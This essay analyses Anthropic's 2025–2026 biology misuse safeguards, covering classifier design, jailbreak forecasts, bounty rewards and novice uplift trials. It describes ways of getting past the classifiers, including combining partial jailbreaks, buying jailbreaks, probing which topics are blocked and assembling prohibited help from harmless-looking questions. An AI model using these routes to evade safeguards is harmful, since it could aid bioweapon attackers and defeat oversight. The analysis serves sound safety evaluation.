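The doubt also affects how reassuring Anthropic's forecast for public jailbreaks is. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on about 10–20% of days, or less. This would mean long interruptions for someone who needs help whenever an experiment fails, but someone who needs only one good session could wait a week or so for the next jailbreak. An attacker with a longer project could also save up questions for the days when a jailbreak works, except those that depend on results they don't have yet.

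Anthropic had a fallback argument in case the premise was wrong. The classifiers aim to block all the uses of concern, including those that need only brief guidance, so an attacker needs a working jailbreak even for a single session. Most jailbreaks also seemed to damage the model's answers, often severely. Anthropic therefore still expected a significant reduction in risk, but admitted that it was harder to be sure of. That assessment seems right, because in a short session the classifiers still apply, but monitoring and repair, which were supposed to make up for the classifiers' mistakes, help much less.

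### Proportionality and the stricter readings

Anthropic could leave this doubt unresolved because it did not think the standard required strong assurance against every threat. It had considered two stricter readings, one that required guarding against every path to harm and one that required completely effective safeguards. Under either, a plausible threat from single sessions would have been a reason to strengthen the safeguards or hold back the model. Anthropic's own reading required it only to judge that threat less likely than the ones it had obstructed.

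Anthropic rejected the stricter readings mainly because it considered them disproportionate. The RSP describes safeguards as proportional when they match the nature and extent of a model's risks, so that the company can maintain rigorous protections without unnecessarily hindering progress. Anthropic argued that the stricter readings would impose disproportionate burdens and could take effort away from its other work on reducing risk. It added that some of the less likely paths would be far harder to guard against.

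To stop a user from getting a useful plan in a single session, the classifiers would have to catch nearly every harmful answer the first time, which would probably mean blocking much more legitimate biology. The early prototype's 44% refusal rate is some evidence of how much legitimate use strict classifiers can block.

The benefits of stricter safeguards are much less certain, since Anthropic had no confident estimate of the risk or the expected damage. It can still reasonably judge a measure too burdensome, as people often must without good numbers, but "disproportionate" is then a judgement rather than a calculation. A reader who thought single-session plans somewhat more likely, or a successful attack somewhat worse, could accept the principle of proportionality and still want stricter safeguards. Anthropic wrote in September that its own staff debated both the size of the risk and whether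 they could meaningfully estimate it.

The exclusion was provisional. Anthropic said it would watch for changes in how long an attacker needs access to a model, how many potential attackers there are, and how complex the path to a weapon is. If a change could materially weaken its argument, the Responsible Scaling Officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. There was already some reason to expect such changes, because Anthropic wrote in its September post that advances in biotechnology were making materials less of a bottleneck, which could make projects shorter or simpler.

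Anthropic planned to base these reviews on continuing consultation with experts and on monitoring its own traffic. Monitoring is especially poor at detecting the single-session threat, because a person who gets a plan in one evening and never returns leaves very little evidence.

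## May 2025: what the narrow scope made possible to build

Anthropic's choice of target also determined what kind of system it could build. Written rules, manual vetting, a bounty and repairs that take days are practical for one kind of weapons project, but would be much harder to run for everything harmful a model might write.

### A list short enough to write down

Like the classifiers in the January research, the classifier guards on Opus 4 started from a written list. Anthropic sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and borderline ones that could be legitimate but were also relevant to its threat models.

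A classifier's list of prohibited topics can be short. The one that Sharma and colleagues published for their earlier chemical-weapons classifiers takes up only a few lines, partly because an international treaty had already defined the class of chemicals it covers. Their list of permitted topics is several times longer and includes everyday chemistry, ordinary tasks such as writing a lesson plan, and crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as phishing. The researchers trained the classifiers to let requests about those crimes through, leaving the model itself to refuse them.

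The permitted list made the classifiers harder to beat as well as less likely to block harmless requests. A classifier scores each text and blocks those above a threshold, which the researchers set to keep false positives under a fixed limit. A classifier that is better at recognising harmless requests can use a lower threshold within the same limit, so it catches more attacks. Adding the examples from the permitted list improved robustness by more than 40%.

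Starting with a broad notion of harm seems to have made the classifiers perform worse. Sharma and colleagues got the best results when they trained the classifiers from a model without any safety training. Starting from a version already trained to be harmless gave worse results, probably because that version had learned broader ideas of what counts as dangerous. This explanation is tentative, since starting from a helpful-only model also gave worse results.

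In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024), Wang, Hughes and colleagues had tried a classifier on a similarly narrow target, bomb-making. They reported progress there but considered the broader problem still open. Clymer and colleagues gave one reason a broad scope is difficult, which is that developers test safeguards on requests meant to represent what attackers would ask, and a representative set is hard to write when there are many routes to harm. The examples used to train a classifier are hard to write for the same reason.

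The target also makes small leaks tolerable. The guard on answers stops a harmful answer partway through, after some text has reached the user. In a test of 10,000 jailbreak attempts on the chemical-weapons version, that text was already harmful in 117 cases. Each would be a failure under a rule against any harmful answer, but a fragment is of little use to someone who needs dozens of complete answers.

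### Blocking few people and vetting the rest

Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect only a narrow range of traffic. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that the company was "trying to really narrowly target the most pernicious" misuses (Perrigo, *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, 2025). Perrigo noted a commercial reason to keep the safeguards narrow, since heavier restrictions would make Claude less useful than its rivals.

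Anthropic also saw a security benefit in the narrow scope, arguing that incentives to discover jailbreaks were "likely somewhat limited" because the guards block relatively few applications. Someone who wants Claude to write a violent story gains nothing by defeating a guard against biological weapons. If the same guard blocked violent stories, many more people would look for ways around it and share methods that a would-be attacker could copy. The argument does not apply to people who attack AI systems for sport, reputation or money, such as the hundreds who got past the first question of Anthropic's public challenge.

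Some legitimate researchers need content that the guards block, so Anthropic designed a system of exemptions. An organisation had to have an established relationship with the company, and Anthropic manually checked that it was legitimate, had basic security measures and had followed the usage policy. An approved organisation could then receive an exemption from certain classifier blocks. Anthropic continued to monitor the organisation's use and kept the right to turn the guards back on.

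Manual vetting works only if few people apply. The refusal rates from the January research give a sense of scale:

| Version of the guards | Effect on Claude.ai traffic | Per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons only, improved method | Refusals rise by 0.38 percentage points | 3,800 more refusals |
| All CBRN weapons, improved method | About 1.74% false positives | 17,400 |
| All CBRN weapons, early prototype | About 44% refused | 440,000 |

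These figures are only roughly comparable, because the lists differed and the first figure counts only additional refusals. Many of the people affected would never apply for an exemption. Even so, a company that blocked close to half its traffic could not vet everyone with a good reason to complain. Requiring an existing relationship also made vetting easier, but it probably disadvantaged independent researchers and new laboratories.

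### Paying by universality

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic invited researchers to attack the new safeguards on an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025). That round ended on May 18. An Anthropic spokesperson told Perrigo that the round had produced one universal jailbreak, which the company patched, and that the finder received $25,000. On May 22 the bounty moved to Opus 4, and Anthropic also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums.

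According to the safeguards report, rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000, with higher payments for jailbreaks that were more universal and produced better answers. Anthropic can set rewards this way because the domain is small enough for a fixed test. Under the later rules in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), participants receive a confidential set of biology questions, and Anthropic uses an internal rubric to score the answers for detail and accuracy. A bounty for any harmful answer would attract many reports of jailbreaks that are of little use to a weapon maker, and Anthropic would need another way to rank them.

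Anthropic calculated that the top reward of $26,000 equals $520 an hour for a skilled red-teamer who needs about 50 hours. That rate assumes the red-teamer succeeds. In the public challenge in February, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total, and four of them passed every question. If each of the four had received $26,000, the whole group would have averaged about $28 an hour. Experts with better odds could expect more, but the bounty is less generous than $520 an hour suggests.

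The bounty also competes with the black market. The novice attacker in Clymer and colleagues' example has less than $30,000 to spend, so a seller could legally earn almost as much from Anthropic as from one such customer, but could earn more by selling to several. Anthropic therefore planned to have outside firms watch for black-market sales of jailbreaks, and to consider raising its rewards if universal jailbreaks proved to be worth more than it paid.

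Anthropic can also use bounty traffic to test its slower monitoring classifiers. It knows that these users are trying to break the guards, so it can run the classifiers on their conversations and count how many successful attacks the classifiers catch. It cannot check the monitoring in a comparable way on ordinary traffic, where it does not know who the attackers are.

### The tests before release

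Before launch, Anthropic tested the guards on two published benchmarks and on material closer to its threat models. It counted an item as blocked if the guards stopped either the prompt or the model's answer.

| Test material | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| WMDP, a benchmark of questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a benchmark of practical virology | 72.3% |
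| Prompts and answers from an internal trial about planning a biological attack | 100% |
| 25 harmful biology questions, rewritten with known jailbreak methods into 10,000 examples | 99.7% |
| Successful attacks from the earlier bounty | 98.3% (earlier guards: 93.1%) |

Anthropic did not expect to block every question in the two public benchmarks. Their creators left out the most dangerous material to avoid spreading it, so neither benchmark contains the questions that most concern Anthropic. Blocking every item would also block a good deal of ordinary virology. The scores of 64.6% and 72.3% are therefore hard to interpret. They suggest that the guards cover topics close to the dangerous material, but the blocked questions may include many that a legitimate virologist would want answered. The 100% on the internal trial is more informative because that material came from people working on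 the kind of task the guards are meant to stop.

The 99.7% result is an average, which can hide a universal jailbreak. About 30 of the 10,000 examples got through. If Anthropic applied roughly 400 rewritings to each of the 25 questions, a single rewriting that worked on every question would account for 25 of those 30. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in their earlier test of the chemical-weapons classifiers and found that no single rewriting got answers to all ten questions. For the release version, Anthropic published only the average.

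The share of old bounty attacks that got through fell from 6.9% to 1.7%. This eased the worry that the smaller classifiers on Opus 4 would be weaker than the ones that red-teamers had spent thousands of hours attacking. But the comparison favours the new classifiers, because the attackers had been looking for weaknesses in an early version of the system and would probably have found different ones in the new classifiers.

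Human testers in the bounty and other red-teaming found several methods that extracted relevant information, mostly in a badly degraded form, and Anthropic said it had effective fixes for all of them. Anthropic also ran a small trial to test whether one of these jailbreaks would help a novice. Twenty-four people with STEM backgrounds but no biology experience had up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for acquiring an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had an unguarded model, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak for them.

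The group with the jailbreak did not do better than the internet group by a statistically significant margin, even though Anthropic gave them an extra day because of technical problems. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both. With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. Anthropic also warned against assuming that other jailbreaks would degrade the model as much.

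### Seven routes to sustained help

Anthropic listed seven ways in which an attacker might still get sustained help from the model, and considered all but the first unlikely.

| Route | Main obstacle |
|---|---|
| Use a publicly known universal jailbreak | Such jailbreaks are hard to find, and Anthropic can detect and patch them |
| Find one privately | Bounty participants and others are likely to find it first |
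| Get a private one from someone else, for example on the black market | The seller must keep it from Anthropic, and buying it risks detection |
| Abuse a trusted user's exemption, or steal that user's access | Vetting, monitoring, security requirements and searches for leaked credentials |
| Steal the model's weights | ASL-3 security controls |
| Use an unguarded copy that another thief has made available | The same controls, and the chance to find the copy and shut it down |
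| Ask harmless-looking questions that add up to useful help | The classifiers' training to block such attempts |

Anthropic's reasoning about private jailbreaks is stronger for novices than for experts. If universal jailbreaks are very hard to find, a novice will probably never find one. But a skilled attacker who does find one can expect it to keep working longer, because bounty participants will rarely find the same method. Against such an attacker, Anthropic would depend more on monitoring traffic.

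The narrow scope helps on some routes but not others. It keeps the number of exempt accounts small, so there are fewer to steal or abuse. It makes no difference once someone has stolen the weights, because they can run the model without any guards. It is a disadvantage against harmless-looking questions, because a guard that blocks less biology lets more of them through.

### One day in five to ten

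Anthropic forecast that a highly effective universal jailbreak would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It expected such jailbreaks to degrade the model's answers at least somewhat, which would further reduce the risk.

Anthropic said that if the safeguards failed and let harmful answers through, it would treat this as similar to a day with a working jailbreak, though worse. It expected such failures to be rare. If jailbreaks were available far more often than forecast, Anthropic thought it would very likely notice and would consider more costly fixes, such as larger classifiers and additional layers of defence.

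Over a 90-day project, the forecast allows for 9 to 18 days with a working jailbreak. The faster Anthropic fixes jailbreaks, the more often new ones can appear without exceeding the forecast. Anthropic said it could often adjust the classifiers within 1 to 10 days, but that an attack exposing a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to address. The table shows what the forecast implies for different repair times. The last column assumes new jailbreaks appear at random.

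| Time to repair each jailbreak | How often a new one can appear | Chance of at least one good day in 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Every 5 to 10 days | Almost 100% |
| 5 days | Every 25 to 50 days | 88% to 99% |
| 10 days | Every 50 to 100 days | 67% to 92% |

The forecast therefore depends on jailbreaks being rare and on Anthropic patching them quickly. If someone published a new one every week, Anthropic would have to patch each within about a day and a half so that a working jailbreak was available no more than one day in five.

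The last column shows that this offers little protection against someone who needs only one successful day, since that person would probably have one within three months.

Gaps between working jailbreaks slow down an attacker who needs steady help. Suppose, for illustration, that a 90-day project gets stuck 20 times, and each time the attacker must wait for the next day with a working jailbreak. If each day has an independent 10% to 20% chance of offering one, the average wait is four to nine days, which adds 80 to 180 days. The project would then take roughly six to nine months. Many people would give up, but an unusually patient attacker might not. If the openings were rarer but lasted longer, the attacker would wait longer for each one but could then solve several problems in a row.

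This is why Anthropic could accept repairs that take days. Clymer and colleagues' example assumes faster routine repairs, with the developer updating its models and classifiers every 24 hours. Jailbreaks could then appear five times as often as with five-day repairs and still be available on the same share of days.

### The cost of blocking every harmful answer

To block every harmful answer, Anthropic would have needed safeguards that catch almost everything on the first attempt. Strictness alone had not achieved this in the earlier research. One prototype refused 44% of traffic, but red-teamers still submitted more than 30 reports with a passing answer to the easiest question.

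However, that refusal rate overstates how often strict guards must refuse harmless requests, because the method was immature. The improved version in the same paper refused far less and let fewer of the recorded attacks through, although no red-teamers had targeted it directly.

They can do less about dual-use requests, where a legitimate researcher and an attacker may ask the same question. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which require developers to grow the pathogen they want to stop. A guard that checks only the text of such a request must either block both people or help both. If it blocked both, more people would apply for exemptions and more would have a reason to look for jailbreaks. Anthropic later met this problem with a stronger model, Fable 5, which it released in 2026 with what it called a "very broad biology classifier".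 According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company then spent several weeks rewriting the list to permit more harmless uses.

Blocking every harmful answer is easy to reject, but Anthropic also had options between that and the narrow scope it chose. It could have covered more kinds of weapon, or blocked more of the borderline uses on its list, and accepted somewhat more false positives. In May 2025 it was already considering extending the guards to some other CBRN threats. The practical advantages of a small domain would shrink gradually as the domain grew, so they are a reason to keep it small but do not determine where its boundary should be.

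## May 2025: what was left unblocked, and the objections

Anthropic's narrow target left several risks open, most of which the company named itself. Some content was outside the classifiers' scope. The classifiers were meant to block other content, but Anthropic did not claim strong assurance that they would. It judged the remaining threats unlikely.

| Risk left open | How Anthropic treated it | Reason it gave |
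|---|---|---|
| Single facts that anyone can look up | Not a target, though often blocked | They add nothing to the tools of 2023 |
| Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Outside the first classifiers | Biology accounts for most of the risk |
| Biological weapons that could kill but not cause a pandemic | Not all targeted | The worst misuses come first |
| Jailbreaks that work on one or a few questions | Content targeted, no strong assurance | A project needs dozens of answers |
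| Threats that need little guidance | Content targeted, no strong assurance | Attackers gain more from sustained help |
| Weapons made by routes it had not modelled | Judged less likely | Consultation with experts |
| Harmless-looking questions that add up | Judged unlikely | The classifiers' design |

These differences matter when someone gets a harmful answer out of the model. Because the safeguards cover only biology, an answer about a chemical weapon doesn't show a fault in them, though a similar answer about a biological weapon might. Outsiders often cannot tell which case they are seeing, because Anthropic does not publish the classifiers' list of prohibited content.

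### Content outside the target

Anthropic's example of a single fact was the chemical formula of a well-known nerve agent. Anyone could find that formula in 2023, so under the company's baseline, providing it adds no harm.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, questioned this exclusion in *Claude 4 You* (2025). He asked how a company that cannot keep a model from giving out a formula will keep it from giving the many steps to something more dangerous. The objection is somewhat weaker if Anthropic never tried to withhold the formula, since a deliberate gap is little evidence of how well the safeguards work elsewhere.

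Mowshowitz also offered the best defence he could reconstruct. If every step is somewhat unreliable and carries some risk of detection, a person who needs many steps will probably get caught. If every step needs its own jailbreak, success on one does not help with the next. And a jailbreak that damages the model may leave it able to recite a formula but unable to guide a difficult project. This last point answers his objection most directly, and Cunningham and colleagues later gave it some support when they measured large drops in accuracy under two jailbreaks. Mowshowitz still worried that "these distinctions are not fully real", but he thought the approach would probably work for now.

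The exclusion of chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons is harder to defend on the same grounds, because the CBRN-3 threshold covers all four kinds. Anthropic said in a footnote to its announcement that it started with biological weapons because it believed they made up the vast majority of the risk. For the other three, the model still had its refusal training, which Anthropic had described as easy to defeat with public jailbreaks. For chemical weapons, this left in place the situation that the ASL-3 standard was supposed to end. The obstacle was not purely technical, since Anthropic had built chemical-weapons classifiers for its public challenge three months earlier. But an earlier version of those classifiers had wrongly blocked many advanced chemistry questions, so adding them would have made the model less useful to chemists.

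Mowshowitz reported that FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, had found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test, and he presented it as a failure of the new safeguards. A response to *Claude 4 You* on the discussion forum LessWrong quoted an easily missed footnote saying that the test had concerned a chemical weapon, so the jailbreak was not evidence against the biology safeguards. FAR.AI later got past those too, but it took roughly 40 person-hours, close to the 50-hour average from the public challenge. Anthropic patched the vulnerability.

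Other companies made similar distinctions. Zach Stein-Perlman, in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), noted that OpenAI wrote of "biological and chemical" dangers but made clear elsewhere that it meant biological ones. He suspected that Google DeepMind, which used the term CBRN, also mostly meant biology. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic grouped known chemical and biological weapons in a single threat model.

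Kaplan told Perrigo that some biological weapons might kill people without causing a pandemic, and that Anthropic was "not trying to block every single one of those misuses". He explained that most other things a terrorist could do might kill 10 or 100 people, whereas a pandemic can kill millions. A pandemic that killed a million people would kill as many as 10,000 attacks with 100 deaths each, so even a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic could save more lives than a large reduction in smaller attacks.

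Kaplan described the worry behind ASL-3 as a novice terrorist gaining a weapon "much more destructive than would otherwise be possible". A biological weapon that kills a few dozen people may not meet that description, because a lone attacker could already do as much harm with explosives. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but it leaves unclear whether the safeguards cover attacks that could kill thousands without starting a pandemic. Anthropic's first RSP defined a catastrophe as an event on the scale of thousands of deaths, and the CBRN-3 threshold does not mention pandemics. Kaplan did not say where between a hundred deaths and a pandemic the classifiers' coverage begins, and publishing that boundary might help an attacker choose a weapon.

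### Content the guards covered without strong assurance

A jailbreak that unlocks one question exposes content the classifiers are supposed to block. Anthropic accepted this because a bioweapons project needs dozens of answers, but an attacker can combine several jailbreaks. Suppose someone has five partial jailbreaks, each of which unlocks a different random 40% of the questions. The chance that a given question stays locked is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. Together the five would unlock about 37 of 40 questions, nearly as many as a good universal jailbreak.

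In practice, partial jailbreaks probably overlap much more than this, because they tend to fail on the same hard questions. The early bounty results support this, since no participant got fully detailed answers to more than six of the ten questions, even across several reports. Someone who collected methods from several participants might have done better. Anthropic has some protection against this because its bounty pays smaller rewards for less universal jailbreaks, which Anthropic can then fix before anyone collects a set.

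Anthropic treated universality as a matter of degree, so it had to decide how far short of universal a jailbreak must fall before it stops mattering. It had no accepted scale for this, and when it later proposed a framework for rating jailbreaks, it wrote that nobody had agreed on how to describe their severity.

Anthropic also stated in its executive summary that its "level of protection is lower" against threats that need little guidance. The doubt about plans made in a single session applies to these threats.

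### Routes outside the threat models

Anthropic assumed that an attacker would pursue the kinds of weapon it had designed its safeguards to address. Based on consultations with experts, it thought this assumption was "highly likely to capture the bulk of the risk", but it acknowledged that it was unsure how likely each threat was relative to the others.

How likely attackers are to take a route depends partly on which routes are guarded, because an attacker who finds the easiest route blocked may try the next easiest. Suppose that a model would raise a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5% on one route and from 1% to 4% on another. Blocking help with the first route would cut the chance of success from 5% to 1% if all attackers kept trying that route, but only to 4% if they all switched to the second. The benefit of a narrow guard therefore depends on how much harder the unguarded routes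 are, which outsiders cannot judge without the threat models.

Secrecy gives some protection, because an attacker who does not know which routes the safeguards cover cannot easily choose an open one. Mowshowitz thought a developer should accept some false positives, partly because a filter that blocked only the most dangerous content would reveal what the developer was worried about. However, anyone can ask the model questions and see which ones are blocked. Someone who does this may attract attention, but only if the monitoring covers the topics they try.

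Anthropic looked for gaps using the same expert consultation and traffic monitoring as in its other reviews, and it committed to reassessing the whole argument at least once a year. Monitoring will reveal a route that Anthropic hasn't modelled only if somebody recognises it as dangerous, so this part of the defence relies mostly on the experts.

### Harm assembled from harmless answers

The hardest objection is that people could ask only harmless-looking questions about ordinary topics and use the answers in a weapons project. Unlike a jailbreak, this does not require the safeguards to fail.

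Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave the problem a formal definition. Let P be the set of all texts that a developer permits. A filter is a function f that passes a permitted text x unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, x′, such as a refusal:

f(x) = x if x ∈ P

f(x) = x′ if x ∉ P

Suppose a prohibited text w consists of parts e₁ to eₙ, arranged according to a structure S. If every part is in P, the filter passes each one, and a user who knows S can then assemble w. A more accurate classifier would not prevent this, because even a perfect filter has this limit if it judges one exchange at a time.

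A developer could also prohibit the parts of a dangerous text, but this would block much legitimate use because the same parts occur in a great many harmless texts. Glukhov and colleagues concluded that filtering cannot guarantee safety unless the developer severely restricts the model's usefulness. At the extreme, a developer could allow only inputs and outputs from a pre-approved list.

The paper also uses Rice's theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide for every computer program whether its behaviour is permissible. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem also has little bearing on questions about biology. The argument about parts is more relevant to Anthropic because it does not depend on programs.

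A later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), measures the problem in terms of information. It considers an "inferential adversary", who can work out a prohibited answer from the model's responses even if none of them states it. To guarantee safety against this adversary, a safeguard must limit how much prohibited information the responses leak. The paper calls this condition "information censorship".

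Limiting how much each answer reveals may not be enough. If a secret is one of 1,024 equally likely possibilities, and each individually harmless answer rules out half of those remaining, ten answers leave only one possibility, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each answer leaks one bit of information about a ten-bit secret. If a filter allowed only a tenth of a bit per answer, 100 answers could still leak the whole secret, provided that they did not repeat one another. A developer who expects dozens of questions over several months would have to set the limit very low.

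Such a limit also affects legitimate users who want some of the same information. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* proposes a safeguard that meets its condition by randomising some responses, and shows that safeguards of this kind must trade usefulness for safety. Experiments also support the worry that people can recover prohibited information from answers that each seem safe.

These results rule out a guarantee, which Anthropic never offered, but they do not show that a novice could build a weapon this way. In Glukhov and colleagues' argument, the user must know the structure S, meaning how the parts fit together and therefore which parts to ask for. That knowledge is much of what a novice lacks. An expert is more likely to have it, but the CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with basic technical backgrounds. This reply is incomplete because Glukhov and colleagues thought that a user might sometimes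 get the structure from the model too. A classifier would then have to recognise a request for an outline as dangerous, even if the outline contained few details.

Anthropic's defence can work even if some parts of a weapons project look harmless. If one essential part is clearly prohibited and has no harmless substitute, blocking it is enough to stop a person who depends on the model for that part. The bottleneck steps Anthropic described may weaken its argument about jailbreaks, but they strengthen its defence against harmless-looking questions. How much they help depends on whether they involve recognisably dangerous knowledge or ordinary laboratory skill.

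If they mostly involve ordinary skill, the objection becomes very serious. Anthropic's explanation of uplift in September 2025 emphasised practical know-how and help when something goes wrong. A biology student needs much of the same help, and a question about a failed experiment need not mention a weapon. If Anthropic treats a model's troubleshooting as a major source of uplift on prohibited topics, it cannot dismiss that help as nearly worthless, and so harmless, on ordinary topics because textbooks and websites already provided the knowledge in 2023. Uplift presumably differs between the two cases, but the public evidence from May 2025 does not show by how much.

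Anthropic relied on the classifiers' design to stop people from assembling a plan out of answers to permitted questions, but its published tests did not examine this directly. The red-teamers had to extract answers to prohibited questions, and the automated tests counted how many such questions the classifiers stopped. A direct test would have let people ask only permitted questions and then scored the plan they produced. The closest test was a small trial with a jailbroken model, in which participants could combine whatever answers they received. It found no significant benefit over the internet alone, but the participants were relying on a jailbreak and may not have looked for harmless substitutes for prohibited questions.

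Glukhov and colleagues recommended treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers often manage weaknesses they cannot eliminate. They suggested controlling who may use a system and monitoring what users do. Anthropic did both, by vetting exempt users and reviewing traffic afterward. Perrigo also reported that the classifiers looked for the long chains of specific questions that someone building a biological weapon might ask.

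Looking at more of a user's history makes it harder to hide a project in harmless pieces, but a reviewer still sees only what the person asked this model, and the person may have learned the rest elsewhere. Privacy rules and limits on how long Anthropic could keep data also made it harder to connect questions asked months apart. Even a complete history may still be ambiguous, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could ask similar questions for months. The useful evidence in that case is who they are, and most users of a public chatbot have not been vetted.

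### Whether the remaining risk was acceptable

In August 2025, Stein-Perlman judged that OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable plan and decent evidence that their safeguards were fairly robust, but "not a full valid safety case". He also thought that misuse through a company's own service was a small problem compared with theft of model weights or AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

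He reasoned partly that a company only needs to avoid adding to the help available from other sources, such as freely downloadable models, models with weak safeguards and stolen models. This makes a narrow scope much easier to defend, because many harmful answers would be available elsewhere. Anthropic could not consistently use this argument, because it measured harm against the tools of 2023. Under that stricter baseline, help that gets past a narrow filter still counts as added harm.

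Stein-Perlman also expected that everyone would notice serious misuse before it became catastrophic, and that companies could then stop offering their models widely. This is plausible for crimes that start small and grow, but less convincing for a pandemic, where the first successful attack could be the catastrophe. Perrigo noted that Kaplan admitted a single attacker who slipped through could cause enormous harm.

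Holden Karnofsky, who has worked on the RSP at Anthropic since January 2025, defended the narrow approach in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argued that a company should seek the most risk reduction per unit of harm to its business, because excessive demands can make safety work less effective by taking staff away from more important problems, encouraging people to follow a rule's wording but neglect its purpose, and turning colleagues against safety measures in general.

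Karnofsky also described how much work even a moderate level of protection required. Staff had to build the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep them cheap to run, answer complaints about false positives, decide on exemptions and make sure that partners used the same safeguards. Much of this work would grow with every domain Anthropic added. He called the result a partial success, because he believed Anthropic would not have achieved this robustness without something like the RSP. But he was unsure whether stopping these particular misuses had been worth the effort, which he worried might have done more good elsewhere. A critic could instead take that doubt as a reason to protect against more misuses.

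Early evidence suggests that the first classifiers blocked few harmless requests, so the extra false positives from covering more weapons or more borderline questions may have been tolerable. When Mowshowitz asked his readers for harmless requests that the classifiers had blocked, he got only a few. One was a joke about a drug laboratory, and another came from someone reading scientific documents, which he thought could be a real problem. He expected most users never to notice the classifiers, except in some areas of advanced biology and perhaps chemistry or nuclear physics. But an appeal to readers is a poor way to measure false positives, because biologists may have been a small part of his audience.

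Karnofsky's principle can help a company choose which protections to add first, but deciding when to stop requires a judgement about how much remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic would lose customers and staff time if it blocked more, while people outside the company would suffer most of the harm if it blocked too little. Perrigo pointed out that in May 2025 no regulator or lawmaker checked whether Anthropic had complied with its own policy.

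## 2025 and 2026: trials of how much help a novice gets and needs

In its case for targeting universal jailbreaks, Anthropic assumes that a novice needs a model's help for weeks or months. Researchers have since tested how much AI models help novices write plans, solve problems on a computer or work in a laboratory. The gains were often large in planning and computer work, but modest at best in the laboratory. None of these trials varied how long people could use a model, so the assumption remains untested.

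### Two days to write a plan

The first planning trials found little benefit from language models. RAND, an American research institute, had 15 teams plan a biological attack and gave some of them language models from the summer of 2023. It found no significant difference in viability between the plans made with and without the models, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain, which was not statistically significant, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026).

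Anthropic found a much larger effect with Claude Opus 4. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten contractors up to two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a bioweapon, and Deloitte graded the plans with a detailed rubric. In the model's system card, Anthropic reported average scores of 25% for people with only the internet, 42% for those who also had Claude Sonnet 4 without safeguards, and 63% for those with Opus 4 without safeguards.

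Opus 4 multiplied the average score by 2.53, a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8. That is a narrow margin for groups this small. If the internet group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the same Opus 4 score would have exceeded the threshold.

Every plan still contained critical failures. Experts who red-teamed the two models found similar problems, and The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* quotes Anthropic's finding that both made "critical errors that would have prevented real-world success for many actors". This fits Anthropic's premise, because a novice with a flawed plan would have to come back for more help when it failed. But a person might be able to fix some of the flaws with a search engine or by trial and error. The trial ended when participants handed in their plans, so it cannot show which flaws could be fixed that way.

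Anthropic's small trial with a known jailbreak tests a different part of the argument, that a dangerous jailbreak must leave the model's answers detailed and correct. The jailbreak helped novices no more than the internet alone. Anthropic confirmed that participants could use it to get relevant answers about virology, so it probably failed to help because it made those answers worse. This supports Anthropic's view, but it is little evidence on whether a dangerous jailbreak must also work on dozens of questions. The support is also weak, because with eight people per group, a difference must be about one and a half times the usual spread between participants for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

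### Planning with the models of 2026

Anthropic ran another virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from 2026. According to *RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of the model's system card, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of Mythos Preview. The ratio is again about 2.5, although the two trials may have differed too much to compare directly. Plans made by people using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6.

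Reflection AI, an American developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran a shorter trial of its model Beam. It recruited 20 people with no STEM education and gave them five hours to plan the production of a dangerous virus, using only the model assigned to them. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a rival open-weight model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero, according to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The Beam users averaged 0.4 points and the Kimi users averaged 6.6.

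Reflection AI concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial could not establish this, because it had no internet-only group and so did not measure uplift. It does suggest that five hours with a strong model are not enough for most people with so little background. But one Kimi user scored 56 points, about 85% of that group's total, in a single short session. For a threat that needs only one capable attacker, this result may matter more than the 17 zeros. One person in 20 is too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the trial cannot show whether the same person would have done well without a model.

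The CBRN-3 threshold concerns people with basic STEM backgrounds, who might have done better than Reflection's participants. An unofficial wiki page, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, describes a tabletop study of people with more training than novices, in which teams of general biologists using Anthropic's Mythos 5 outperformed specialist teams.

### Biology on a computer

The largest gains for novices came in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI training data. The 57 novices worked on problems from eight sets of biology tasks. They had between an hour and a half and 13 hours, depending on the task, and could consult several models at once.

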